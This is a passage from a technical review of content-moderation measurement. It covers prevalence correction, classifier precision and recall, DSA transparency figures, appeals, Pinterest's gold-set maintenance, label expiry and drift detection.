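The false positive rate, *f*, can be very different on a gold set than on live traffic, which is a problem for estimating *r* and *f* from the gold set Pinterest already uses to approve its labellers. In one policy area, GPT-5 with an untuned prompt had a false positive rate on the gold set 4.5 percentage points higher than a single human reviewer's, and three language models voting together had one 2.7 points lower. Since a rate can't be negative, the reviewer's must have been at least 2.7%, and GPT-5's at least 7.2%. If *f* were 7.2% on live traffic, a measured prevalence of 0.19% would give a negative corrected prevalence. The gold set presumably has far more borderline items than live traffic.

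A random sample of items can also be misleading, because prevalence is measured by views. Suppose popular memes make up 1% of items but 30% of views, and the labeller wrongly flags 0.3% of the permitted memes and 0.014% of other permitted items. Its false positive rate is then about 0.1% per view but only 0.017% per item. Using the per-item rate in the formula would give a corrected prevalence of 0.19%, almost the same as the uncorrected figure.

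Pinterest avoids both problems by having people review a random part of each day's sample and reweighting their results in the same way as the main estimate. Error rates from this check apply to what users saw, including popular items and those with high risk scores.

### Disputed labels

The correction has a more basic limitation when people disagree about the reference labels, because the formula always gives the prevalence implied by the labels used to measure *r* and *f*. If those labels are wrong or follow a different reading of the policy, the corrected figure will be wrong or follow that reading too.

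In a hypothetical set of a million chatbot answers, 1,000 clearly break a rule against tailored medical advice. Another 3,000 give the standard adult dose of ibuprofen, and policy experts disagree about whether those break the rule. The labeller flags 900 of the clear violations, 1,500 of the standard-dose answers and 996 of the remaining answers, so measured prevalence is 0.34%.

| Experts' ruling on standard doses | Labeller's recall | Labeller's false positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
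|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 90% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
| Violates | 60% | 0.10% | 0.4% |

Each result is correct under its own ruling, and more data would not show which ruling to use. If the team settled each case by majority vote, the result could be anywhere between 0.1% and 0.4%, and the confidence interval would not reflect the dispute. It would be better to publish both figures until the policy's owner chooses a ruling.

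Disputed items may make up a large part of what a labeller flags. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's false positives are usually close to the policy's boundary and rarely harmless. They still count these as errors, because the metric has to follow the written policy. That is reasonable when experts can give a firm ruling, but it doesn't help when the experts disagree.

Reviewers who judge misinformation without looking for evidence may share the labeller's false beliefs. The correction would then estimate the proportion of views that go to claims the reviewers think are false. Pinterest does not name the policy areas it measures, so its results are not evidence that the method works for misinformation or professional advice.

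### Estimating a classifier's precision and recall

A team can use the same kind of sample to measure the accuracy of a classifier that removes content. The team records the classifier's verdict on each sampled item, has the item labelled separately, and reweights the counts so that precision and recall are shares of views instead of items.

Suppose the classifier in the sampling example flags all the high-risk content and nothing else. Its precision is 800 / 10,000, or 8%, and its recall is 800 / 1,000, or 80%. Without reweighting, recall would look nearly perfect, because the classifier flagged 400 of the 402 violations in the sample.

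To estimate precision, a team only needs to label flagged items. Recall also depends on how many violations the classifier missed, which the team can only find by labelling items the classifier passed. In the example, the labelled sample of passed items contains only two violations. A count of two is consistent with an expected count of about 0.2 to 7.2, so recall could be anywhere from 53% to 97%, even though the full sample contains 402 violations.

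Labelling errors also do the most damage among items the classifier passed. A labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted items will add about ten false violations to the two real ones, reducing estimated recall from 80% to 40%. Experts should therefore check every apparent miss before recall is calculated, which is feasible when there are only a dozen.

A sample based on views also leaves out anything the classifier blocked before anyone saw it. That makes sense for measuring what users see, but it excludes many of the classifier's correct blocks and false alarms. To measure the classifier's accuracy, the team has to sample from everything users submitted and decide how much weight to give blocked items, which have no views.

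### What platforms disclose in the EU

Article 15(1)(e) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Since July 2025, a common template has included fields for accuracy, precision and recall, along with the method used to calculate them. Platforms published the first reports in this format in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, and many published another in August.

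In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci collected the figures that eight large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The table gives them in per cent. The last column is the share of violating items, which the platforms did not report but which can be calculated from the other three columns. If accuracy *A*, precision *P* and recall *R* all describe the same set of items, that share is (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*].

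| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 96 | 52 | 1 or less |
| Instagram | 100 | 97 | 73 | under 2 |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 98 | 87 | roughly 7 |
| Pinterest | 92 | 96 | 93 | roughly 74 |
| Snapchat | 84 | 94 | 95 | impossible (over 100) |
| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 | about 96 |
| X | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.7 | about 75 |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 | about 1 |
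| YouTube, ads | 97.7 | 96.3 | 99.96 | about 59 |

The platforms evidently measured different things. Meta's figures for Facebook are consistent with a random sample of live content, in which nearly everything is permitted. On such a sample, a classifier that never flagged anything would be about 99% accurate, so the 100% accuracy means very little. The 52% recall is more informative, though it may treat violations as misses when human moderators caught them.

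TikTok's recall has a different basis. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, the same figure as its recall in the table. "All violating content" probably means all the violations TikTok found, because it can't count the ones nobody noticed. If so, 93.8% is the share of known violations that automated systems handled without human review, and a post that both the systems and the reviewers missed would not lower it. For the first half of 2025, before the template applied to its reports, TikTok (2025) gave an "accuracy rate" of 99.2%. The fall to 91.8% is more likely to reflect a new definition than worse moderation.

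Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures cannot all come from one set of items, because that precision and recall would require accuracy of at least about 89%. Averaging over countries might explain the mismatch, since Snapchat reported by country instead of by language. Snap also published a second version of its report in April (*European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)*, 2026). YouTube's recall of 0.15% seems too low for a platform that reported about 30 million actions on its own initiative in six months. YouTube may have counted violations very differently for users' content and for ads.

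The law allows much of this variety because it doesn't define accuracy. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, point out that a platform could base its figure on complaints, on a fresh review of sampled decisions, or on no numbers at all. Even with a clear definition, the error rate depends on the denominator. Meta's enforcement report gives a global precision of about 91% on Facebook at the end of June 2026, so about 9% of its enforcement actions were mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also gives mistakes as a share of all content, at less than 0.1%.

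None of the figures in the table is specific to misinformation. The template breaks results down by language, not by type of content, so a platform can comply without publishing how often it wrongly removes posts as misinformation. The closest figures are counts, which don't show how many removals were correct or how much misinformation the platform missed. For instance, LinkedIn removed 11,956 items as misinformation on its own initiative in the first half of 2025.

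Even the counts may be incomplete. *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026), a Danish brief from Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that Snapchat put 91% of its moderation decisions in vague "other" categories, compared with 70% for Facebook and 49% for Instagram. Some of those decisions could concern misinformation, and the brief's breakdown has no category for professional advice.

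Outsiders can measure some of what platforms don't report. For Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), fact-checkers labelled random samples of 500 posts per platform and country, with widely viewed posts more likely to be chosen. This is a sound way to estimate how much misinformation people see. To calculate a classifier's precision and recall, the fact-checkers would also need the platform's verdict on each post and a sample of the posts it had removed.

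### Why successful appeals are a poor measure of error

Appeals are the easiest way to get information about wrongful removals, because platforms already record them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. According to Agarwal and colleagues, users had contested about 165 million decisions, so about 30% of the complaints succeeded.

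The share of appeals that succeed is not the error rate for all removals, because people choose which decisions to contest. Many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal, and someone who sincerely believes a false claim has as much reason to appeal as someone who posted a true one. Dividing reversals by all removals is also misleading, because it treats every removal that nobody appealed as correct. If users appeal 1% of removals and win 30% of those appeals, the platform can report 99.7% accuracy regardless of how many of the other removals were wrong. It can also raise this figure by granting fewer appeals.

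Agarwal and colleagues argue that successful appeals still give a minimum for the error rate. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. If the reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were mistakes, regardless of who chose to appeal. A platform that had promised an error rate of no more than 3% would have broken its promise, even if up to 36% of the reversals were mistaken or made out of goodwill. But if it had reversed only 10,000 removals, that would not show that it had kept the promise.

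The argument holds only if the platform matches each reversal to one of the million removals and judges the appeal on the same evidence and under the same policy. It also needs a target set in advance, which the Digital Services Act does not require. Agarwal and colleagues have not tested the method on real records.

Appeals against removals also don't reveal violations the classifier missed, since nobody appeals when a platform leaves their post up. User reports reveal some of them. If reports lead the same platform to confirm 140,000 violations that it had first left up, its recall can't be higher than 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%, provided the million removals include every violating post it took down by any route. The true figure could be far lower, because users can only report what they see and recognise as a violation, and a reader who believes a false health claim is unlikely to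 report it.

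## Keeping expert labels current as policies and content change

Before Pinterest lets a language model label content for its prevalence estimates, it tests the model on a gold set. The test is useful only while the set is current. A new version of the policy can make some of its labels wrong, and new kinds of content can make it unrepresentative. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company deals with both problems.

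### Where the labels come from

Pinterest ranks its sources of labels by how much it trusts them. The people who wrote the policy rank highest and have the final word on what it means. Specially trained experts, who label the gold set, come next, followed by team leads, who supervise ordinary reviewers. Large teams of reviewers, language models and other classifiers rank lowest, but they can label far more content at a much lower cost. Pinterest uses the experts' small set of labels to score these lowest-ranked sources.

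Pinterest therefore sides with those who think policy experts should decide which labels are correct. The main alternative is to estimate the correct label from many ordinary reviewers, giving more weight to the reliable ones.

The ranking leaves open how well the experts' own labels match the policy. Tian and colleagues want each label to reflect the intent of the written policy, but the experts who assign the labels didn't write it. The paper gives no figure for how often the experts agree with the policy writers or with each other. Experts' first answers are not always final either, as Dobi and colleagues mention a gold set that experts had already gone through a second time to correct. If the policy writers labeled a random hundred items without seeing the experts' answers, the results would give a rough estimate of how often the two groups disagree.

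### Agreement and correctness

Pinterest measures agreement between reviewers separately from correctness, because reviewers can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose two reviewers label 200 images for adult content and both flag the same 100. Their Cohen's kappa is 1, but if 30 of those images are medical drawings labeled as permitted in the gold set, each reviewer's precision is 70%.

As in prescriptive annotation generally, low agreement points to unclear rules or poor training, and at Pinterest it triggers a review. High agreement with low correctness suggests that the reviewers have all misunderstood the same rule, so the company would retrain them on it. Tian and colleagues don't discuss another possible explanation. If the policy never mentions medical drawings, the reviewers may have read it correctly, and only the experts know about the exception. Adding a sentence to the policy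 would then work better than more training.

### Choosing new items for the gold set

Each label in the gold set is tied to a fixed version of the policy, and each release of the set is also fixed, so the company can trace what a past score meant. Candidates for the next release come from sources such as user reports and the daily prevalence samples. Dobi and colleagues add that when a widely viewed item is flagged as a violation day after day, experts study it to decide whether it reveals an ambiguity in the policy or a new kind of threat, or is a false alarm. False alarms go into the gold set.

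Pinterest looks for gaps in its gold set by using an image model to sort content into 256 clusters of similar images. Coverage is the share of clusters that contain at least one gold item, so a set with items in 240 clusters has 94% coverage. This is a fairly weak requirement, because one permitted photo covers a cluster even if the set has no similar-looking violation.

The company also measures how far the mix of clusters in the gold set differs from the mix in live traffic, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a cluster makes up a share *p* of the gold set and *q* of live traffic, and *m* is the average of the two, then

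JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*),

where each sum runs over all the clusters. The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no clusters in common.

A small example has two clusters, swimwear and food. The gold set is half swimwear and half food, while live traffic is 10% swimwear and 90% food, so the averages are 30% swimwear and 70% food. The first sum is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.7) = 0.126. The second is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) = 0.168. Averaging the two sums gives a divergence of about 0.15.

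Pinterest does not aim to reduce this figure to 0, because it deliberately fills the gold set with rare and difficult content. If the figure rose while the gold set stayed the same, that would show that live content had changed, but not whether labelling had become less accurate.

The last step is to choose which candidates the experts will review. Pinterest trains a model to predict, from an image's features, how likely the gold set is to already contain a similar image, and it favours candidates with low scores. If the set has hundreds of swimwear photos and hardly any anatomical drawings, a new drawing gets priority. This is a good way to find gaps, but an unusual image can be irrelevant to the policy, so experts will probably spend some time on harmless images.

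### What happens when the policy changes

When Pinterest changes a policy, experts relabel the existing gold set under the new policy. Comparing each item's old and new labels shows what the change does before it affects any users. In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot company replaces a rule against all dosing information with one against tailored medical advice, and its experts relabel 1,000 answers.

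| | New label: violates | New label: permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old label: violates | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| Old label: permitted | 20 | 530 | 550 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

The number of violations falls by 130, but 170 labels have changed. The 150 newly permitted answers give standard doses, and the 20 newly prohibited ones give personal advice without mentioning a dose, such as telling a heart patient to stop taking blood thinners. The people who wrote the policy can read both groups and may find answers they did not mean to affect.

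A classifier that had matched every old label would now have a precision of 67% and a recall of 94%, so its F1 would fall from 100% to 78% even though the classifier had not changed. Pinterest therefore scores every reviewer and model again on the new labels. Reviewers need rescoring as much as models do, since *PolicyShiftGuard* notes that even a well-labelled item is easy to misjudge when a small clause changes the correct answer.

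Tian and colleagues use only the new labels for this, arguing that the overall score would fall if a labeller had got worse at the unchanged rules. But gains on the changed items can offset that loss. A new prompt could fix 40 of the 170 changed items and break 40 of the 830 unchanged ones, leaving overall accuracy the same. Scoring the two groups separately would reveal this without any extra labelling.

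Some of the label changes in this comparison will be unrelated to the policy change. If experts contradict their own earlier labels on 3% of items, about 30 of the 1,000 labels would change even under the old policy. A team could estimate this rate by having experts relabel a couple of hundred items under the old policy at the same time.

Relabelling everything after a policy change is expensive. *Case as Judge*, a paper from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, tests a method that classifies posts by a vote among stored precedents, so only the precedents affected by a change need new labels. The paper simulated a change to a policy on hostility between men and women by adding four exemptions, including one for legal education, which changed the labels of 10,000 out of 50,000 posts. The method's average recall fell only slightly, from 83.9% to 82.8%, while the best competing method's fell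 from 78.6% to 66.1%. But the researchers knew which posts were affected because annotators had checked every post for the exemptions. A team that has to guess which items a change affects will miss unexpected ones that a full relabelling would catch.

To measure trends, Dobi and colleagues periodically relabel older content under the current policy. Otherwise, a stricter rule would look like a rise in violations.

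### Two tests for two kinds of problem

After approving a language model, Pinterest keeps testing it in two ways. One test uses only the items added in the latest release of the gold set. A lower score suggests content drift, meaning users have started posting things the model handles badly. The other test runs the same model and prompt on the frozen release used to approve them. Since the items and labels have not changed, a different score suggests a fault in the system, such as a bug, an altered software component or a model that answers inconsistently. Model providers can also update a model without much notice, so Pinterest pins the version where it can.

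Tian and colleagues interpret each test separately, but the combination is more informative.

| Score on frozen set | Score on new items | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No problem that these tests can detect |
| Steady | Falls | Content drift |
| Falls | Falls | A fault in the system, possibly with content drift as well |
| Falls | Steady | A fault that affects only older items, or one hidden by easier new items |

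These results cannot show whether the cause is a gradual change in how the experts interpret the policy. If they slowly begin to treat sheer clothing as nudity, without anyone rewriting the rule, new items get the stricter label and frozen items keep the old one, so the model's score falls on new items only. Content drift produces the same pattern, so the team could waste weeks looking for a new kind of image. To tell the two apart, experts would have to relabel part of the frozen set without seeing their earlier answers.

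Another weakness of the test on new items is that they are probably harder than average, because Pinterest chooses many of them for being unlike anything it already has. Scoring human reviewers on the same items would help, because a harder batch should lower their scores too. If two releases each add 100 violations, a fall in recall from 88% to 80% could also easily be due to chance.

### How models compare with one reviewer

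Tian and colleagues publish scores for one category, adult content, and only as differences from a single non-expert reviewer's. The table gives some of these differences in percentage points. The "balanced" prompts are meant as a compromise between missed violations and false alarms.

| Labeller | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +4.0 | −2.8 | +3.4 |
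| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +13.5 | +16.5 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5, prompt to minimise false alarms | −10.3 | −0.5 | −6.8 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced prompt | +9.0 | +20.0 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o, balanced prompt | +6.6 | +18.9 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | +22.5 | +47.7 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, balanced prompt | +22.6 | +57.2 | −2.7 |

Most of the models find more violations than the reviewer does and wrongly flag many more permitted images. Even with a prompt written to minimise false alarms, the false positive rates of the two Gemini models are 40 to 44 points above the reviewer's. GPT-5 with that kind of prompt is the exception on false alarms, but it misses more violations than the reviewer does.

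Pinterest withholds the absolute scores, but the differences are enough to estimate them. The share of the gold set that Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged was 33.2 percentage points higher than the reviewer's. If *v* is the share of violations in the set, then 22.5*v* + 47.7(1 − *v*) = 33.2, which makes *v* about 58%. The changes in precision then imply that the reviewer had a recall of about 75% and a false positive rate of about 13%. Gemini 2.5 Pro must have caught nearly all the violations while wrongly flagging about 60% of the permitted images. Its F1 is almost the same as the reviewer's because F1 does not count permitted items that a labeller correctly passes.

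Tian and colleagues conclude that the models are about as good as one non-expert. That is fair for GPT-5 with the balanced prompt but overrates Gemini, even if Gemini's false positive rate is lower on live traffic.

Newer models don't all follow this pattern. Dobi and colleagues report that in two more policy areas, GPT-5.4 had lower recall and a lower false positive rate than one reviewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was higher on both measures. In one of these areas, giving GPT-5.4 the full policy document raised its recall from 8 points below the reviewer's to 2 points above.

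None of this shows how well the upkeep works. Tian and colleagues do not report the size of the gold set, the cost of relabelling it, or any fault or drift the two tests have caught.

### Labels that expire

A label for medical advice or misinformation can become wrong over time even if the policy and the text stay the same. Labels for adult images need to change only when the policy or its interpretation does, because whether a photo shows nudity doesn't depend on the date.

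*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a change in a European urology guideline. The 2024 edition recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan, but the 2025 edition removed its recommendations for the drug after the withdrawal of its US approval for urothelial cancer. Under a rule against advice that contradicts current guidelines, a chatbot answer suggesting the drug could have been permitted in 2024 and prohibited in 2025. OpenAI prohibits tailored advice "that requires a license", so a new licensing law could also change the right label, even if OpenAI's wording stayed the same.

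Expired labels seem to be common in subjects that researchers return to. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 16,501 reviews of medical evidence from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of clinical studies. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of these (33%). In 2011, for instance, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, reviewers thought they might, though the benefit could be small. The 33% probably overstates how fast medical labels expire in general, because new evidence is a common reason to repeat a review. Questions with changed verdicts make up only about 4% of all the questions in the collection.

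When a label is out of date, a correct answer can be counted as an error. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined questions whose answers can change over time, drawn from five popular tests of factual accuracy. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions were out of date, depending on the test. One stored answer still named China as the most populous country. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of these questions. These figures are approximate because the automated search for current answers was wrong about a tenth of the time.

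The simplest precaution is to record the date on which a label was correct. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, did this for 1,913 claims that language models had made in answer to questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. One claim, that the government had not announced a decision to abolish a tax exemption for gifts, could become false if a new tax bill were announced. The answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, yet none of the 14 earlier datasets they examined ties its labels to a stated date. Checking a claim cost about $7.50, so rechecking the whole set every quarter would cost roughly $57,000 a year.

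Label expiry would also interfere with Pinterest's test on a frozen set. A model that learned the old facts in training will keep matching expired labels, and its steady score will hide the problem. If the model searches the web, it may find the new facts and have correct answers marked wrong, and the lower score would look like a fault in the system. A frozen test for misinformation therefore needs a stated date and a saved copy of the evidence. The date alone isn't enough, because models recall superseded guidance poorly. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that their accuracy on past guidelines was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current ones.

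The gold set that a team uses for current decisions needs new labels when policies or content change. Many benchmarks stay current by adding new questions, but *DeepFact* (2026) revises the labels of existing items through repeated audits, which is closer to what a gold set needs. A team could make such audits less work by recording the guideline, law or fact-check behind each label. When one of those sources changes, the team can look up every label that depends on it.

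Letting a model write the new labels unchecked would be risky. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines, including changes to doses and patient eligibility. Given both the old recommendation and the new evidence, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but applied only 77.9% of them in full. Another model did most of the grading, but two clinicians checked 300 answers from a smaller model and also found that it recognised far more revisions than it fully applied. Omitting a condition such as "only for patients with normal kidney function" could easily reverse a label for medical advice.

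Other parts of Pinterest's method would need changes too. Pinterest ranks sources as if the people who know the policy best can also judge the content best, but some labels for medical advice would need a pharmacist as well as a policy expert. Clusters of similar items are also less useful for text. "Five people died" and "only one person died" would probably fall in the same cluster, and a gold set could reach full coverage while containing only the true statement. A better measure of coverage would count the rules, exceptions and listed claims for which the set has both a violation and a near miss.

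Some claims have no single source whose revision would prompt a review. The label on the red wine paragraph, for example, depends on decades of conflicting studies, and a new study may appear at any time without any agency changing its guidance. The policy's owner could set a review date for that label, perhaps a year ahead, and leave the item out of the scores if nobody has rechecked the label by then.

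## Detecting drift when few new labels are available

Between reviews of its gold set, a team has plenty of new content and the classifier's outputs for it, but hardly any new expert labels. Whether the team can tell that the classifier is becoming less accurate depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of change

If *x* is a piece of content and *y* is the label it should get, three things can change over time.

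- The mix of content, *p*(*x*), changes when users raise new subjects or reword old ones. Suppose a chatbot blocks "What dose should I take for my back?", and users start asking what dose a pharmacist would give a character in a short story. The policy still prohibits the answer, but the classifier may never have seen the request in this form.
- The share of violations, *p*(*y*), changes when, for example, an outbreak makes a familiar false cure more popular. Each post looks the same as before, so recall and the false positive rate don't change, but precision does. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision rises from 47% to 64% if violations go from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic.
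- The label that a given item should get, *p*(*y*|*x*), changes when a policy's owner decides that a standard dose now counts as tailored advice, or when new evidence overturns an accepted health claim. The classifier gives the same verdicts as before, and some of them are now wrong.

These changes often happen together. When a new weight-loss drug goes on sale, users ask about it in new words, more of them ask what dose they should take, and the policy's owner may add a rule about it.

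### Comparing old and new content

The most direct method is to test whether this week's messages differ from those of a reference period. An embedding model turns each message into a list of numbers, so that similar messages end up close together. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares the two batches:

MMD² = mean *k*(old, old) + mean *k*(new, new) − 2 × mean *k*(old, new).

Each mean covers all pairs of different messages, and *k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖²/*σ*) is a similarity score, equal to 1 for identical messages and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant *σ* sets how quickly the score falls as messages get further apart. If the average similarity is 0.60 between old messages, 0.62 between new ones and 0.55 between an old and a new one, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.10 = 0.12. To check whether 0.12 is unusually large, the team shuffles all the messages into two random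 batches 1,000 times and recalculates MMD² each time. If only eight shuffles give 0.12 or more, the difference between old and new messages is unlikely to be due to chance.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole batches, so it is suited to detecting reworded requests that look ordinary one at a time. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) similarly uses batch tests to catch people who copy a language model through many queries that each look harmless.

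A team can also train a second classifier to tell old messages from new ones. If it does better than chance on messages it hasn't seen, the mix of messages has changed, and the ones it most confidently identifies as new show how. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) suggested in *Failing Loudly* that people label those messages and check the original classifier's verdicts against the labels, to see whether the change has hurt its accuracy. Their experiments used images and are now dated, but the suggestion is still good.

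Checking whether a shift makes the classifier less accurate matters because content changes all the time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared English prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. MAUVE, a score that approaches 0 as two sets of text diverge, averaged 0.54 for prompts from different periods and 0.05 for prompts from different places. A chatbot company that starts serving a new region will therefore probably set off an alarm for changed content, even if its classifier works just as well there.

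### Flag rates and confidence

Monitoring the classifier's own output, such as the share of messages it flags or its average confidence, requires no new labels. But the flag rate can stay the same while recall falls. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 0.1% of messages are violations. If recall drops to 75% while violations rise to 0.113% of messages, the classifier flags 0.185% of messages both before and after, but the violations it misses rise from 150 to about 283 per million messages.

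In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a milder case in real data. They trained a small classifier on older comments from the public dataset Civil Comments and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. The flag rate, the average predicted toxicity and the classifier's uncertainty barely changed, and a measure of change in the text stayed far below its alarm threshold. But the labels showed that missed toxic comments had risen from 6.5% to 7.7% of all comments. About half the later comments were toxic. If the same was true of the earlier ones, recall fell only from about 87% to 85%, a drop many teams would tolerate.

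The text alarm was also set too high. It did not go off even when the researchers switched to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. But the flag rate and uncertainty rose sharply in that test, so output monitoring can detect a large change.

A change in the classifier itself can also change the flag rate. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that toxicity scores from Google's Perspective API varied enough between evaluation periods to alter the ranking of the models it was scoring. Pinterest's test on a frozen gold set would help distinguish this from a change in content.

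### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods go further and estimate the classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled content. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence, which takes three steps.

1. Measure the error rate on old items that have labels, say 8%.
2. Find the confidence level that 8% of those items fall below, say 0.7.
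3. Count the new items below 0.7. If they make up 12% of the total, the estimated error rate is 12%.

On older image and text models, this method's estimates were two to four times closer to the true accuracy than those of earlier methods. But it counts a confident mistake as a correct answer, so it would miss the error when a classifier confidently passes a reworded violating request. It also estimates overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of how well the classifier catches rare violations. If 0.1% of messages are violations, a ten-point fall in recall lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

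Current estimates are far less precise than that. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) used a second model to predict whether a guard model's verdicts were right. The method is meant for settings where privacy rules stop people from reading users' messages. They tested three guard models on 13 datasets of harmful requests, attacks and harmless text. Each dataset in turn stood in for new content, and the second model had labelled examples only from the other twelve.

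The guard models were right on 58% to 69% of items, averaged over the datasets. GPT-5.4, with ten labelled examples in its prompt, correctly judged 76% to 84% of their verdicts. GPT-5.4 gave no probabilities, so the researchers used smaller models to test confidence. The smaller models' confidence differed from their accuracy by at least 20 points on average, so it can't be used to measure the guard models' accuracy. The smaller models were better at ranking verdicts: when one of them, Phi-4, ranked those of gpt-oss-safeguard, the top fifth were right about 37 points more often than the bottom fifth. A team could use such a ranking to choose which items experts should label first.

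### Disagreement between models

Using GPT-5.4 to judge a guard model's verdict amounts to checking whether two classifiers agree, because GPT-5.4 has to work out the right label itself first. Earlier research tried to estimate accuracy from agreement. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four datasets by combining agreement with logical rules, such as that an item can't belong to two particular categories at once.

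The weakness is that both models may make the same new mistake. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of items, independently, so they disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of items. If a new phrase then makes both wrong on the same 5% of items, each model's error rate rises to 14.5%, but disagreement falls to about 17%. Shared errors like these seem to explain why two models agreed so closely in the study of breast-cancer videos.

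### Why unlabelled content cannot reveal a new label rule

None of these methods can detect a change in the correct labels if the content stays the same. For example, users could send exactly the same million messages next month whether the policy's experts still permit standard doses of ibuprofen or have started to treat them as violations. The embeddings, flag rate, confidence and disagreement between models would be the same in both cases, because they are all calculated from the messages alone. Any method that uses only these measures would therefore reach the same conclusion in both cases and be wrong in one.

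Garg and colleagues proved a general form of this. Even someone who knew everything about the old labelled data and the mix of new content could work out a classifier's accuracy on the new content only by making assumptions strong enough to determine the new labels. Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't remove the need for those assumptions.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, changed outcomes in a dataset of 1.37 million loans and left the applicants' data alone. None of the monitors' readings changed, which confirmed that label-free monitors can't detect a change that affects only the outcomes.

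A detector can also miss a change that does show up in the content. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) compared 14 detectors on seven data streams, none from content moderation. One detector that used only the content ranked first when the researchers scrambled the content, but about thirteenth when they swapped labels or made one class rarer, even though making a class rarer changes the mix of content. Such a change would be even harder to detect in moderation, because a rise in violations from 0.1% to 0.2% alters only one message in a thousand.

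The detectors that did best on swapped labels tracked the classifier's errors, and the test gave them the correct label right after each prediction. No moderation team gets correct labels that quickly. Teams often have information outside the messages, such as a record that the policy or a medical guideline has changed, but a gradual shift in how experts read the same rule leaves no such record.

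### What a check with labels costs

Suppose a team wants to know whether recall has fallen from 85% to 75%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall that size (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of violations it needs from each period is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 247.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% level and 80% power. Detecting a five-point fall instead of a ten-point one raises *n* to about 900. If the earlier recall is known almost exactly, about 113 new violations are enough to detect the ten-point fall.

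Someone has to find these violations without relying on the classifier, because otherwise the sample would leave out the ones it misses. If 0.1% of messages are violations, experts must label about 247,000 random messages to find 247. At one minute per message, that takes roughly 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work, for each period.

Targeted sampling makes this practical. Suppose a second, very sensitive model picks out 10,000 of a million messages, and these include 950 of the 1,000 violations. Experts label a random 2,600 of the 10,000 and find about 247 violations, and the team counts how many of them the main classifier caught. Finding that many by sampling randomly from all the messages would take about 247,000 labels, or 95 times as many. Risk scores like Pinterest's, which raised the share of violations in a sample by 6 to 11 times, would reduce the 247,000 only to between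 22,000 and 41,000, and having to reweight the results would offset some of that reduction.

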